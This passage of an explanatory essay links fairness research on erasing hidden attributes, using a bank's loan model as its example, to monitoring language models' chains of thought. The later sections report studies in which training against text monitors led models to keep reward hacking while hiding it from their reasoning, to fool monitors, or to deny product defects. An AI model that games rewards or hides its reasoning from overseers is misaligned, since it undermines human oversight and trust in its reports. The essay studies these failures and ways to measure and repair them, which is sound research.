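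| Erasure probability in training | Complied, original direction erased | Complied, recomputed direction erased |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% |

At a probability of 0.3, the model had learned to decline without the original direction, but a new search still found a direction that it depended on. The old eraser apparently did not remove this new direction. At 0.5, erasing the recomputed direction hardly stopped the model from declining either, so the model no longer relied on any single direction that the search could find.

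Xie and colleagues wanted this outcome, and their training rewarded it directly. A bank that trained its encoder with a gender eraser in place would want to avoid it. The bank's training would reward a new encoding of gender only to the extent that gender helped predict repayment, so the change might be slower or less complete than in Llama 3.

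## What is lost when the hidden information is useful

Training an encoder to predict repayment favors keeping information about gender only if gender, or something correlated with it, helps the prediction. When it does help, removing it makes the predictions worse. Some of that loss is mathematically unavoidable, and some comes from the removal methods. There is also a case for leaving useful information in the side channel and accepting that readers will see only part of the information the model uses.

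### Groups with different repayment rates

Suppose 70% of the women who apply for a loan would repay it, but only 30% of the men would (these are the groups' base rates). If the bank's decisions are independent of gender, it lends to the same share of each group, say 50%. It then refuses at least 20% of the women a loan they would have repaid and gives at least 20% of the men a loan they won't repay, so the two error rates sum to at least 40%.

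Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no other approval rate does better. Let Y be 1 for applicants who would repay and Ŷ be 1 for those who get a loan. In any group,

error rate = E|Y − Ŷ| ≥ |E[Y] − E[Ŷ]|.

If the bank lends to a share a of both groups, the triangle inequality gives

error rate for women + error rate for men ≥ |0.7 − a| + |a − 0.3| ≥ 0.4.

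So at least one group has an error rate of 0.2 or more. The proof uses only the decisions, so it holds however the bank made them independent of gender. By the data processing inequality, it also covers every representation that contains no information about gender. If approval rates may differ by some amount, the minimum sum of the two error rates falls by that amount. Lending to 55% of women and 45% of men would lower it from 0.4 to 0.3.

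The overall error rate can hide this loss. If men were only 5% of applicants, the bank could lend to 70% of each group. It might then make no mistakes about women and be wrong about 40% of men, for an overall error rate of 2%.

Zhao and Gordon tested an adversary on 1994 US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person's income was at least $50,000. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had incomes that high.

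| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

The bound explains little of the change here. Income is hard to predict from these data, so the errors summed to 27.5% even without an adversary. At a weight of 5, the bound requires a sum of at least 16.5%, well below the actual 29.5%. Closing most of the gap between men and women added only two points to the sum. Raising the weight to 50 added another 6.5 points and closed the gap by only 0.4 more, which suggests that the extra error comes from the training method rather than from independence itself.

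How much is lost also depends on which kind of fairness the bank wants. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) describes accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups. A perfect predictor meets this requirement even when base rates differ, but its predictions then can't be independent of gender.

### Probes that use features of the task

Removal can also do more damage than the bound requires. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trace this damage to the probe that many methods use to locate an attribute. In the earlier homeownership example, the probe used an irrelevant feature because it improved accuracy, but Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use features of the task even when they add no accuracy.

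They assume that some numbers in the representation encode only the task, others encode only the attribute, and the second group identifies the attribute perfectly. Their probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary when trained long enough on linearly separable data. If the task features happen to separate the examples nearest the boundary, the probe can widen its margin by tilting the boundary to use those features.

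Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a profession classifier that takes two numbers, p for profession and g for gender. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of people. Surgeons have a positive p and women have a positive g.

| Person | p | g | p after one projection | (2p + g)/√5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, surgeon | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.34 |
| Man, surgeon | 3 | −3 | 3.6 | 1.34 |
| Woman, teacher | −3 | 3 | −3.6 | −1.34 |
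| Man, teacher | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −1.34 |

A probe that reads only g classifies everyone's gender correctly, and the people nearest its boundary are 1 unit away. But p + 2g equals 3 for every woman and −3 for every man, so everyone is 3/√5 (about 1.34) units from the boundary p + 2g = 0. The maximum-margin probe therefore uses p as well as g, even though women and men are equally likely to be surgeons.

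Iterative nullspace projection then removes the direction (1, 2), which changes p to

p − (p + 2g)/5 = 0.8p − 0.4g.

The profession classifier used only the sign of p before the projection, so gender made no difference to its output, but now it does. For example, suppose two new people both have p = 1, a woman with g = 3 and a man with g = −3. After the projection, her p is −0.4 and his is 2.0, so the classifier labels her a teacher and him a surgeon. The projection also leaves some information about gender, since the new values of p average −1.6 for women and 1.6 for men. A second round removes the only remaining direction and puts everybody at (0, 0), which erases profession as well.

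LEACE, which uses averages instead of a probe, does better on these four people. It moves both surgeons to (2, −1) and both teachers to (−2, 1), which erases gender and keeps profession. But it also mixes g into p, so an unchanged profession classifier could still misclassify people unlike these four.

Adversarial training has a related problem. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, which both the profession classifier and the adversary take as input. If that number is p, the nearest people are 1 unit from the boundary between professions, but if it is (2p + g)/√5, everyone is 1.34 units away. An adversary that predicts gender from the sign of the number is right half the time in both cases, so maximizing the margin selects the version that uses gender.

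In this example, no adversary could infer gender from the number in that version, because women and men have the same two values. The decision still depends on g. Someone with p = 1 is classified as a surgeon if g is 3 (score 2.24) but as a teacher if g is −3 (score −0.45). A perfect adversary guarantees that the number is independent of gender among the people it trained on, but a network can achieve that by using gender to cancel something else.

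### Tests on classifiers that ignored the attribute

Kumar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by applying removal methods to classifiers that had no reason to learn the attribute. They trained each classifier only on examples with one value of the attribute, such as tweets by women. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged.

In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Two tasks used tweets from Elazar and Goldberg's study, with gender and race as the attributes. In a fourth, artificial task, the classifier looked for number words, and the attribute was text length. Kumar and colleagues varied how often the task label and the attribute agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

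Whenever there was a correlation, repeated projection reduced the sentence-pair classifier to guessing and left both tweet classifiers below 60% accuracy. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In the artificial task with 80% agreement, when the classifier's accuracy began to fall, changing only the text's length moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The projection had made the classifier depend more on length than it did at the start.

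This is also a problem for *Amnesic Probing*, because accuracy dropped after projection although the model had not used the property. Its check with random directions would not reveal the mistake, since random directions are unlikely to match the task features. Its other check, which restores the property's true value, might reveal it.

For adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues needed a measure of use rather than presence. They took the examples that break the usual correlation, such as contradictions without negation words, and defined

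spuriousness = |1 − (model's accuracy on them) / (clean classifier's accuracy on them)|.

If a classifier that ignores negation gets 80% of these right and the model gets 60%, the score is 0.25. In the artificial task, where the researchers could also change the attribute directly, the correlation between the two measures was 0.83 at one level of label noise and 0.95 at another.

On sentence pairs, adversarial training lowered the score but left it well above zero. It did not significantly lower the score on the other three tasks. On the artificial task, the score was zero after ordinary training and above zero after adversarial training. Adversarial training raised the score on the sentence pairs and the artificial task when it started from a classifier that ignored the attribute.

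Kumar and colleagues also object to using probe accuracy as evidence that removal failed. If the task label and the attribute agree 80% of the time, a probe can predict the attribute with 80% accuracy from a representation that encodes only the task label. Elazar and Goldberg used balanced data, so this does not explain their main results, but it does apply to a bank whose repayment rates differ between men and women.

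The proofs assume a frozen encoder and linear classifiers, but the experiments did not need to. They used at most 10,000 examples per task, so the amount of damage may differ on larger datasets. Kumar and colleagues expect similar failures from any removal method that relies on a probe.

### Leakage among people with the same outcome

When base rates differ, the conflict remains even without probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a representation can reveal an attribute. It can reveal the outcome, which is itself a clue to the attribute, or it can reveal the attribute even among people with the same outcome, which is called conditional leakage. He and colleagues prove that linear erasure cannot prevent both and still leave a useful linear score.

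Suppose a linear score u averages 2 for applicants who repay and 0 for those who don't, and that within each class it averages the same for men and women. With base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, women then average 1.4 and men 0.6. In general, the two averages differ by

β (E[u | Y = 1] − E[u | Y = 0]),

where β is the gap between the base rates. LEACE makes the averages of men and women equal, so this difference has to be zero. If β isn't zero, either the score no longer separates the average repayer from the average defaulter, or it differs by gender within at least one class. To keep the separation of 2 in both groups, the bank's score would have to be 0.8 lower for a woman than for a man with the same outcome.

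He et al. prove that if a representation is fully independent of an attribute but still informative about a correlated outcome, it must leak the attribute among people with the same outcome. Stronger erasure would not prevent this leak, even if Obliviator reached the independence it aims for.

One test of the effect used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. In the scenario, the hospital shares vectors computed from the images so that others can detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others, a difference (β) of 0.77. The diagnosis alone therefore identifies tubes with an AUROC of ½ + β/2, or 0.886.

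This table gives AUROCs for vectors from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. TC-LEACE is the remedy that He and colleagues propose.

| What the classifier predicts | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
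| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. The hospital might have missed this if it had looked only at the attack on all patients, which did worse than using the diagnosis alone.

LEACE also made the vectors much less useful to linear classifiers, and He and colleagues traced 73% of that loss to comparisons between patients with and without a tube. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every group, and the diagnoses are Δ standard deviations apart with or without a tube, the AUROC for patients with both conditions against patients with neither is

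Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Before erasure, the AUROC among patients without tubes was 0.886, which makes Δ/√2 about 1.21. With β at 0.77, the formula gives 0.61. The measured figure fell from 0.949 to 0.614, although a fuller version of the prediction overestimated the total loss from such comparisons.

TC-LEACE removes the covariance between the vectors and the attribute separately among patients with a pneumothorax and patients without one, rather than across all patients as LEACE does. This requires removing at most two directions from the vectors. The hospital needs tube and pneumothorax labels to fit the formula but can apply it to new images without labels. The vectors may still reveal tubes through the diagnosis, because the constraint applies only within each group.

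TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, but it did not make the tubes harder to detect. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest attacker did about equally well after either method. A linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE, scoring 0.624 compared with 0.606 after LEACE, probably because He and colleagues had only about 100 images of tubes without a pneumothorax from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When they fitted TC-LEACE on the same vectors they released, a linear attacker scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups, close to guessing.

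A repeat of the tests on photographs of faces used 85 pairs of attributes and four image encoders. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage in place. TC-LEACE helped mainly when the attributes were strongly associated. Its average advantage over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

Another method, which subtracts the average difference between groups, was worse than no erasure on the X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes by 0.066 to 0.142. The homeownership example had the same problem, because shifting the two groups by different amounts left them with no values in common.

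For a monitored channel, the bank would compare applicants with the same ten answers rather than the same outcome. This is because, in the guarantor example, z was independent of gender across all applicants but identified gender completely among those who gave the same guarantor answer.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Zhao and Gordon's bound covers one attribute, but a monitored channel excludes everything outside its list of concepts, so the loss depends on how much information about the outcome the list omits. For an input X, concepts C and outcome Y, this amount is I(Y; X | C), the information about the outcome that the input provides beyond the true concepts. If the ten answers leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty about repayment and the whole file would leave 0.4, the list is missing 0.2 bits.

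Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labelling concepts is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. Automated methods that use large pretrained models to suggest and label concepts still tend to produce less accurate classifiers than ordinary networks. A model confined to concepts that lack something the task needs will be inaccurate. He concludes that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

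He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They treat the representation of each concept as two parts, one that carries the concept itself (C̄ᵢ) and a residual that carries anything else (Rᵢ). R stands for all the residuals together. Sufficiency requires the residuals to supply everything the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Localization requires the information about a concept to stay in the part that a person would correct:

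I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i means all the other concepts. Suppose z contained a copy of the missed-payment answer. The answer itself would then add nothing to what z already provides, so the left side would be zero. The right side would be positive if missed payments help predict repayment, and the leakage would not be benign.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for the model's errors after every concept has been replaced with its true value:

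L_int = E[−log P(y | C, R)].

For a sufficiently flexible final layer, the lowest achievable value of this loss is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training cannot change H(Y | C), so reducing the loss means increasing I(Y; R | C), which is the sufficiency condition. This loss rewards the encoder for putting useful information in z, whereas the residual penalties described earlier make the model rely less on z.

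The derivation does not guarantee localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training favours simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where corrections appear is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

His main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The leaky model had 500 unlabelled numbers alongside the concepts and a linear final layer. He trained the comparison model's final layer on true concepts, which keeps leakage low.

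| Measure | Leaky model with L_int | Low-leakage model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUROC for the concepts | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The leaky model was also the more accurate of the two throughout the series of corrections. This depended on the added loss. Without it, several kinds of leaky model hardly improved when given correct concepts, although the same kinds did improve when they had all 112 concepts.

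Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, the leaky model and the low-leakage model shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as two low-leakage models trained from different random starts (4.45). Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01. He argues that the leaky model is no less interpretable by the measures researchers normally use, so critics need to say which kind of interpretability leakage damages.

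### Correcting a model and monitoring it

These measures suit someone who works with the model and can correct it. A radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs wants the diagnosis to improve, and L_int trains the model to improve it in response to such corrections. But a monitor must use the concepts the model reports to judge why the model made a decision.

Accurate concepts do not settle that question. In the bird experiment, some of the decisions must have depended on information outside the concepts, since that information produced the extra accuracy. If the low-leakage model performs nearly as well as 22 predicted concepts allow, the leaky model identified about a quarter of the birds correctly only by using information that a reader of the concepts would not see.

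A good response to corrections is also limited evidence, because a model that relies on a copy of a concept in z can still do well when the concepts are correct. L_int discourages relying on the copy only where the encoder's prediction, which z still contains, is wrong. If that prediction is always right on the training data, the loss is the same whether the final layer uses the correct concept value it is given or the copy in z.

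One of Espinosa Zarlenga's own experiments separates correction from reporting more clearly. He chose 22 units in an ordinary network and trained the network with L_int but no loss for predicting the concepts. The network learned to respond to corrections made through those units. Without corrections, the units identified their concepts with an average AUROC of only 80.8%. A person could correct this network effectively even though a monitor reading the same units would often be wrong about the concepts.

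Comparing the largest weights can also miss the side channel. Suppose the five largest weights all belong to concepts and add 2 each to a score, while 500 unlabelled numbers in the side channel add 0.1 each. The concepts then contribute 10 in total and the side channel contributes 50.

Averages can also hide problems from a monitor. Suppose z causes the bank to refuse 200 of 10,000 applicants for a reason outside the list, and most of them would have defaulted. The bank's accuracy improves, the ten answers stay as accurate as before, and corrections still help most applicants. But anyone who reads the answers of those 200 people will be misled about why the bank refused them.

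Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a reader cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that when concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. The practical choice is then between two partial explanations, one of which comes from a much more accurate model. This argument holds if the explanation is supposed to account for the outcome, but not if it is supposed to account for the model's decision. A model with a hard bottleneck of ten answers may be wrong about many borrowers, but the bank's staff can reproduce every decision from those answers. Under Regulation B, a lender must give the factors behind its decision, so this difference matters more to the bank than the accuracy of the concepts.

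He also accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, meaning correlations that fail outside the training data, but regards this as a general weakness of neural networks. That is a fair defence of concept models as a class, but it is less reassuring for a bank that installed a monitored channel to catch such shortcuts.

The bank could keep the more accurate model and monitor it differently, by comparing each applicant's decision with and without z, as Debot and Marra do for their independence score. If the decisions differ, the ten answers do not explain the outcome, and staff could review the file. The share of files that need review would directly measure the extra work the incomplete list creates.

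## Whether the evidence carries over to models that reason in text

The bank can run its loan model with and without z because z is a single number in a known place. A language model that reasons in text has no such separate part. Its side channel is the network's own internal computation, which also produces the text that people read. The parts of the two systems correspond roughly like this:

| | Loan model | Language model that reasons in text |
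|---|---|---|
| Monitored channel | Ten named reasons | Chain of thought |
| Side channel | z and the decimals of the scores | Internal computation, and any private meaning in the wording |
| What the side channel should not decide by | Gender, or anything outside the ten reasons | Any reason that the text omits |
| Reader during training | An adversary that predicts gender | A monitor, usually another language model, that looks for misconduct |
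| Independent check | A new attacker with labelled examples | A comparison of the text with what the model did |

Most experiments on removing hidden information used classifiers, so their results may carry over only in part.

### What is harder and what is easier

Elazar and Goldberg had a race label for every tweet, so they could train an attacker to predict race and count its mistakes. Nobody has labels for the reasons that a chain of thought leaves out. Without such labels, an adversary has nothing to predict and an erasure method has no group averages to equalise, so a developer can test only for misconduct that somebody has thought of.

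A developer also cannot remove the internal path. The loan model still works without z, but a language model needs its internal vectors to write anything. Even if a design makes the model answer from its text alone, the network can still compute internally while it reads that text.

On the other hand, z can carry gender without hurting the loan model's performance, whereas a language model that leaves steps out of its text may fail the task. Long problems have needed written steps because an ordinary transformer can do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) used only test problems that required written steps, namely three kinds of puzzle on which the small model Qwen3-4B scored below 20% without written reasoning and above 90% with it.

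Another advantage of monitoring an ordinary transformer is that a reader of the prompt and the chain of thought has access to all the information the network has. The network computes its internal vectors from the prompt and the text so far, so they cannot contain information missing from both. In the loan model, by contrast, z can contain facts from the file that a reader of the ten reasons never sees. The transformer's reader may still be unable to work out what the network will do with the information.

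*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) splits a monitor's shortfall into two parts. The first comes from failing to predict the model's output from the prompt and reasoning text, and the second from failing to recognise misconduct in that output. Using the model itself to predict its outputs removes the first part.

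They also show why necessary text need not be enough for a monitor. Let X be the prompt, C the chain of thought, O the output and B the behaviour the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. B depends only on the prompt and the output, so once O and X are known, B reveals nothing more about C. The chain rule then gives

I(O; C | X) = I(B; C | X) + I(O; C | B, X).

The left side is the information the text gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives. It is positive whenever the model needs its text to solve the task, but a monitor for B benefits only from the first term on the right. Suppose the text settles which of two equally likely methods a program will use, while the choice to cheat does not depend on the text. The left side is then one bit, but that bit does not help the monitor detect cheating.

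The first term also limits every possible monitor. For the best one, the gain in accuracy from reading the text as well as the prompt is at most

√(2 I(B; C | X)),

with the information in natural units, each worth 1.44 bits. If the text carries 0.02 units about cheating, no monitor can gain more than 20 percentage points by reading it.

### Changing the text and watching the answer

The most direct test of whether a model uses its reasoning is to change the reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues compare the probability p of the model's answer after its own reasoning with the probability q of the same answer after a change. They remove the text, paraphrase it, or replace it with equally long reasoning about an unrelated task. For removal and replacement, the score is

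(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

A score near 1 means the answer depended on the text, and a score near 0 means it did not. If removing the text lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.91. But a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 still scores 0.83, so a confident model can score highly even when it barely needs the text.

To validate the scores, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model into three deliberately faulty versions. One received the answer in its prompt, so it had no need to reason. Another learned to produce irrelevant text before answering, and the third learned to write its steps in a code. They report that the scores distinguished these faults, though the signs appeared at different points in training. A fault that arises by accident may be milder or mixed with others, so this validation does not show how often the scores would detect one.

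Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, intervened inside the network instead. They ran each model on one prompt with reasoning and on a shorter prompt without it. At a given layer, they replaced the vectors at the reasoning's positions with vectors from the shorter run, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they did the same at random positions elsewhere in the prompt. Their index for the layer is

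(reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop),

which they set to zero if it is negative or if both drops are tiny. Drops of 0.9 and 0.1 give an index of 0.8.

On yes-or-no questions, the index averaged across layers ranged from zero for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for a version of Phi that sends each token through only some of its parts. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, compared with 0.0065 for Phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but lacks the same training for reasoning. On ten questions about common misconceptions, no answer scored above 0.01. On 20 school maths problems, the index averaged 0.37 and ranged from 0 to 0.868, with five problems scoring zero.

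The near-zero results are weaker evidence of a bypass than they appear. The prompts about misconceptions contained no reasoning for the model to use or ignore, only the instruction "Let's think step by step". The maths prompts contained worked solutions, but these were supplied in the experiment rather than written by the model, which was DialoGPT-large, an older chat model not trained to reason.

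The replacement may also have hidden some dependence. The new vectors came from the same positions in the shorter prompt, which could contain the answer. Inserting them could raise the answer's probability, and the index counts any such rise as zero. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues add that attention may already have copied information from the reasoning to other positions, so a zero at a late layer does not rule out earlier use. The high scores on some maths problems are better evidence, because they show that those answers depended on vectors at the reasoning's positions.

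Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested newer models on their own reasoning. They cut each chain of thought at successive points, let the model continue many times from each cut, and looked for passages that changed the probability of the eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. On difficult science questions, 41.9% of the chains from GPT-OSS-120B contained at least one such passage. On ethical judgements, only 15.0% of the chains from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B did.

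A chain without such a passage could still have determined the answer through many small changes. The test can also miss an essential step if the model reliably writes that step again after it is cut, in the same way that backup components can hide the importance of a deleted attention head.

### What happened when training penalised the text

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

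Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that actual shortcuts also rose by 26%. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

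Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning. That makes it less likely that they would have fallen during training anyway, although the comparison involves only two runs.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar effect a year earlier in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They used one language model to read another's reasoning. As Liu, Williams-King and colleagues summarise the work, this caught far more misconduct than watching actions alone. But when training penalised bad intentions in the reasoning, the text came to look harmless while the misconduct continued.

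In their information theory study, Anwar and colleagues reproduced the problem with a smaller model and tasks that had known loopholes. In a coding task, the model had access to two tests but not a third. In a maths task, any negative answer earned the same reward as the correct one. In a third task, which involved translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, any output with valid syntax was rewarded. The monitor was a fixed language model with 7 billion parameters, and one version of the training added a reward when the monitor judged the reasoning honest.

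On the coding task, this reward reduced cheating for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 steps. Cheating then returned, and the monitor could no longer detect it from the text. On the other two tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when training rewarded only the task, and it fell further when training also rewarded honest-looking text. Leaving the text out of the reward therefore did not always keep it useful for monitoring. Google's comparison run had a better outcome, but Anwar and colleagues set up their experiments to encourage cheating. They first trained the coding model on examples of cheating, and they included hints about the loophole in the maths prompts.

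### The comparison with an adversary at chance

These results resemble the Twitter experiment in which the adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy while a new attacker reached 56.0%. In each case, training improved the score on the detector it optimised against, but the improvement stopped being good evidence that the researchers had changed what they wanted to change. They discovered this only through a measurement that training had not used.

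But the bank's adversary is meant to remove gender from the side channel, while a penalty on written reasoning acts on the monitored channel. If a perfect adversary read everything the final layer reads and still could not detect gender, the decision would contain no information about gender. When a perfect text monitor finds no sign of cheating, however, the model may have stopped cheating or may have only stopped mentioning it. The data processing inequality does not show which, because the output does not depend on the text alone. So a stronger adversary would bring the bank closer to its goal, but a stronger text monitor would still not penalise cheating that the model doesn't mention.

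The penalty can also succeed by making a language model stop cheating, as it partly did at first with the coding model. The adversary cannot succeed this way, because an encoder cannot change an applicant's gender. Whether the language model continues to avoid cheating depends on how much reward honest work earns compared with cheating that the monitor misses.

The evidence of failure also differs. The attacker's 56.0% proves that race was still in the representation. Google's 36.4% shows only that hacks continued without an explicit mention. A better reader might or might not have recognised them from the text. The monitor in the experiments by Anwar and colleagues also never learned from the model it was judging, so it was more like an adversary that had stopped training. A monitor that kept learning might have remained effective for longer, though the Twitter adversary kept learning and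 still missed information.

The fairness results therefore give a general reason to be cautious about treating a training signal as proof of success. We can't use them to estimate how much a language model will leave out of its text, because the attributes, penalties and measures are all different.

### Leaving the text alone and measuring it

One response is to keep monitors out of training so that their readings remain useful as evidence. Google cites its accidental penalty as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the readability of current reasoning fragile and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

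They do not rule out all training on the text. They say that supervising the reasoning might make it safer, but that researchers need to understand the trade-off. They also point out that developers can influence the text unintentionally. If training rewards final answers that look good, the same preference may spread to the reasoning, because many of the same weights produce both. If developers use a monitor to find and repair flawed training tasks, they may gradually favour models whose reasoning does not reveal the remaining flaws.

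Leaving the text alone is useful only if a developer can tell when it gets worse. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose scoring text for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed for the output). They intend the scores as an early warning. The scores do not test whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning or matches its final output.

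That limitation mattered in the experiments by Anwar and colleagues, who used the same scores on a 0-to-4 scale. Legibility was above 3.9 for every model they trained, including those that cheated and fooled the monitor. Adding the reward for honest-looking text raised coverage from 0.81 to 1.67 on the coding task and from 2.13 to 3.27 on the maths task, even though the monitor became less accurate on both. A developer relying on these scores would have concluded that monitoring was improving.

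*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator. When several indicators get worse together, the earliest broken condition in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

Some changes can go unnoticed because nobody has yet built a test for them. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, but that the benchmark for this did not exist when Google released the model.

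### Training the text to be informative

Anwar and colleagues argue for a different kind of training, which rewards text for being informative about the output without asking any monitor's opinion. For each prompt x, the model produces several chains of thought and outputs. The reward for a chain c and its output o is

(1/|o|) [log P(o | x, c) − log P̄(o | x)],

where |o| is the output's length and P̄ is the average probability of that output over all the chains sampled for the prompt. Suppose there are four chains, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the chain carries about 1.54 bits about the output, before dividing by length. If the output were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be zero.

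When they added this reward to training that also included the monitor, cheating gradually disappeared from the coding task and never developed in the maths task. In the Lean task, cheating fell but did not disappear.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* turned the reward into a separate training stage that could repair a finished model. The stage focuses on the least informative chains of thought. It also limits how far the model's outputs can change for a given prompt and chain, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by giving its words private meanings. Training the bank's final layer on true answers serves a similar purpose, since it ties each reason to its ordinary meaning.

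They tested it on a coding model that had learned to cheat while keeping its text innocuous. In this table, the monitor reads only the chain of thought:

| Training applied | Cheated | Solved properly | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer text | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Information reward, no limit on outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
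| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, uncaught cheats fell from about 85 to 17 per 100 tasks. Most of this drop came from less cheating, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained. When the researchers swapped chains between the old and new models, the old model could already turn the new chains into correct programs. Its programs must therefore have depended at least partly on the text, even though the text had been a poor guide to its cheating.

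The method also partly repaired a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the original model. The monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5% before the repair.

Models without a deliberate fault improved too. On one set of harmful requests, a text monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting whether the response would be safe rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. A linear probe on the model's internal vectors was more accurate both before and after, rising from 71.4% to 80.2%. The vectors seem to have held the information in a more usable form, though the probe may also have gained from training on labelled examples.

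These results weaken the case for never training the text, but they do not show whether the method holds up when a model is under lasting pressure to get around it. Anwar and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether the gains survive further training and adaptive attempts at evasion, especially as models get better at reasoning without text.

### Less need to write

Leaving the text alone cannot prevent that last change. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little control over their written reasoning, and presented this as reassuring. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave a less optimistic picture. It examined how well models perform without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they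 write in one.

Models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning or certain changes in architecture did better without written reasoning. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of eight is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls performance without written reasoning and control over the reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects the chain of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

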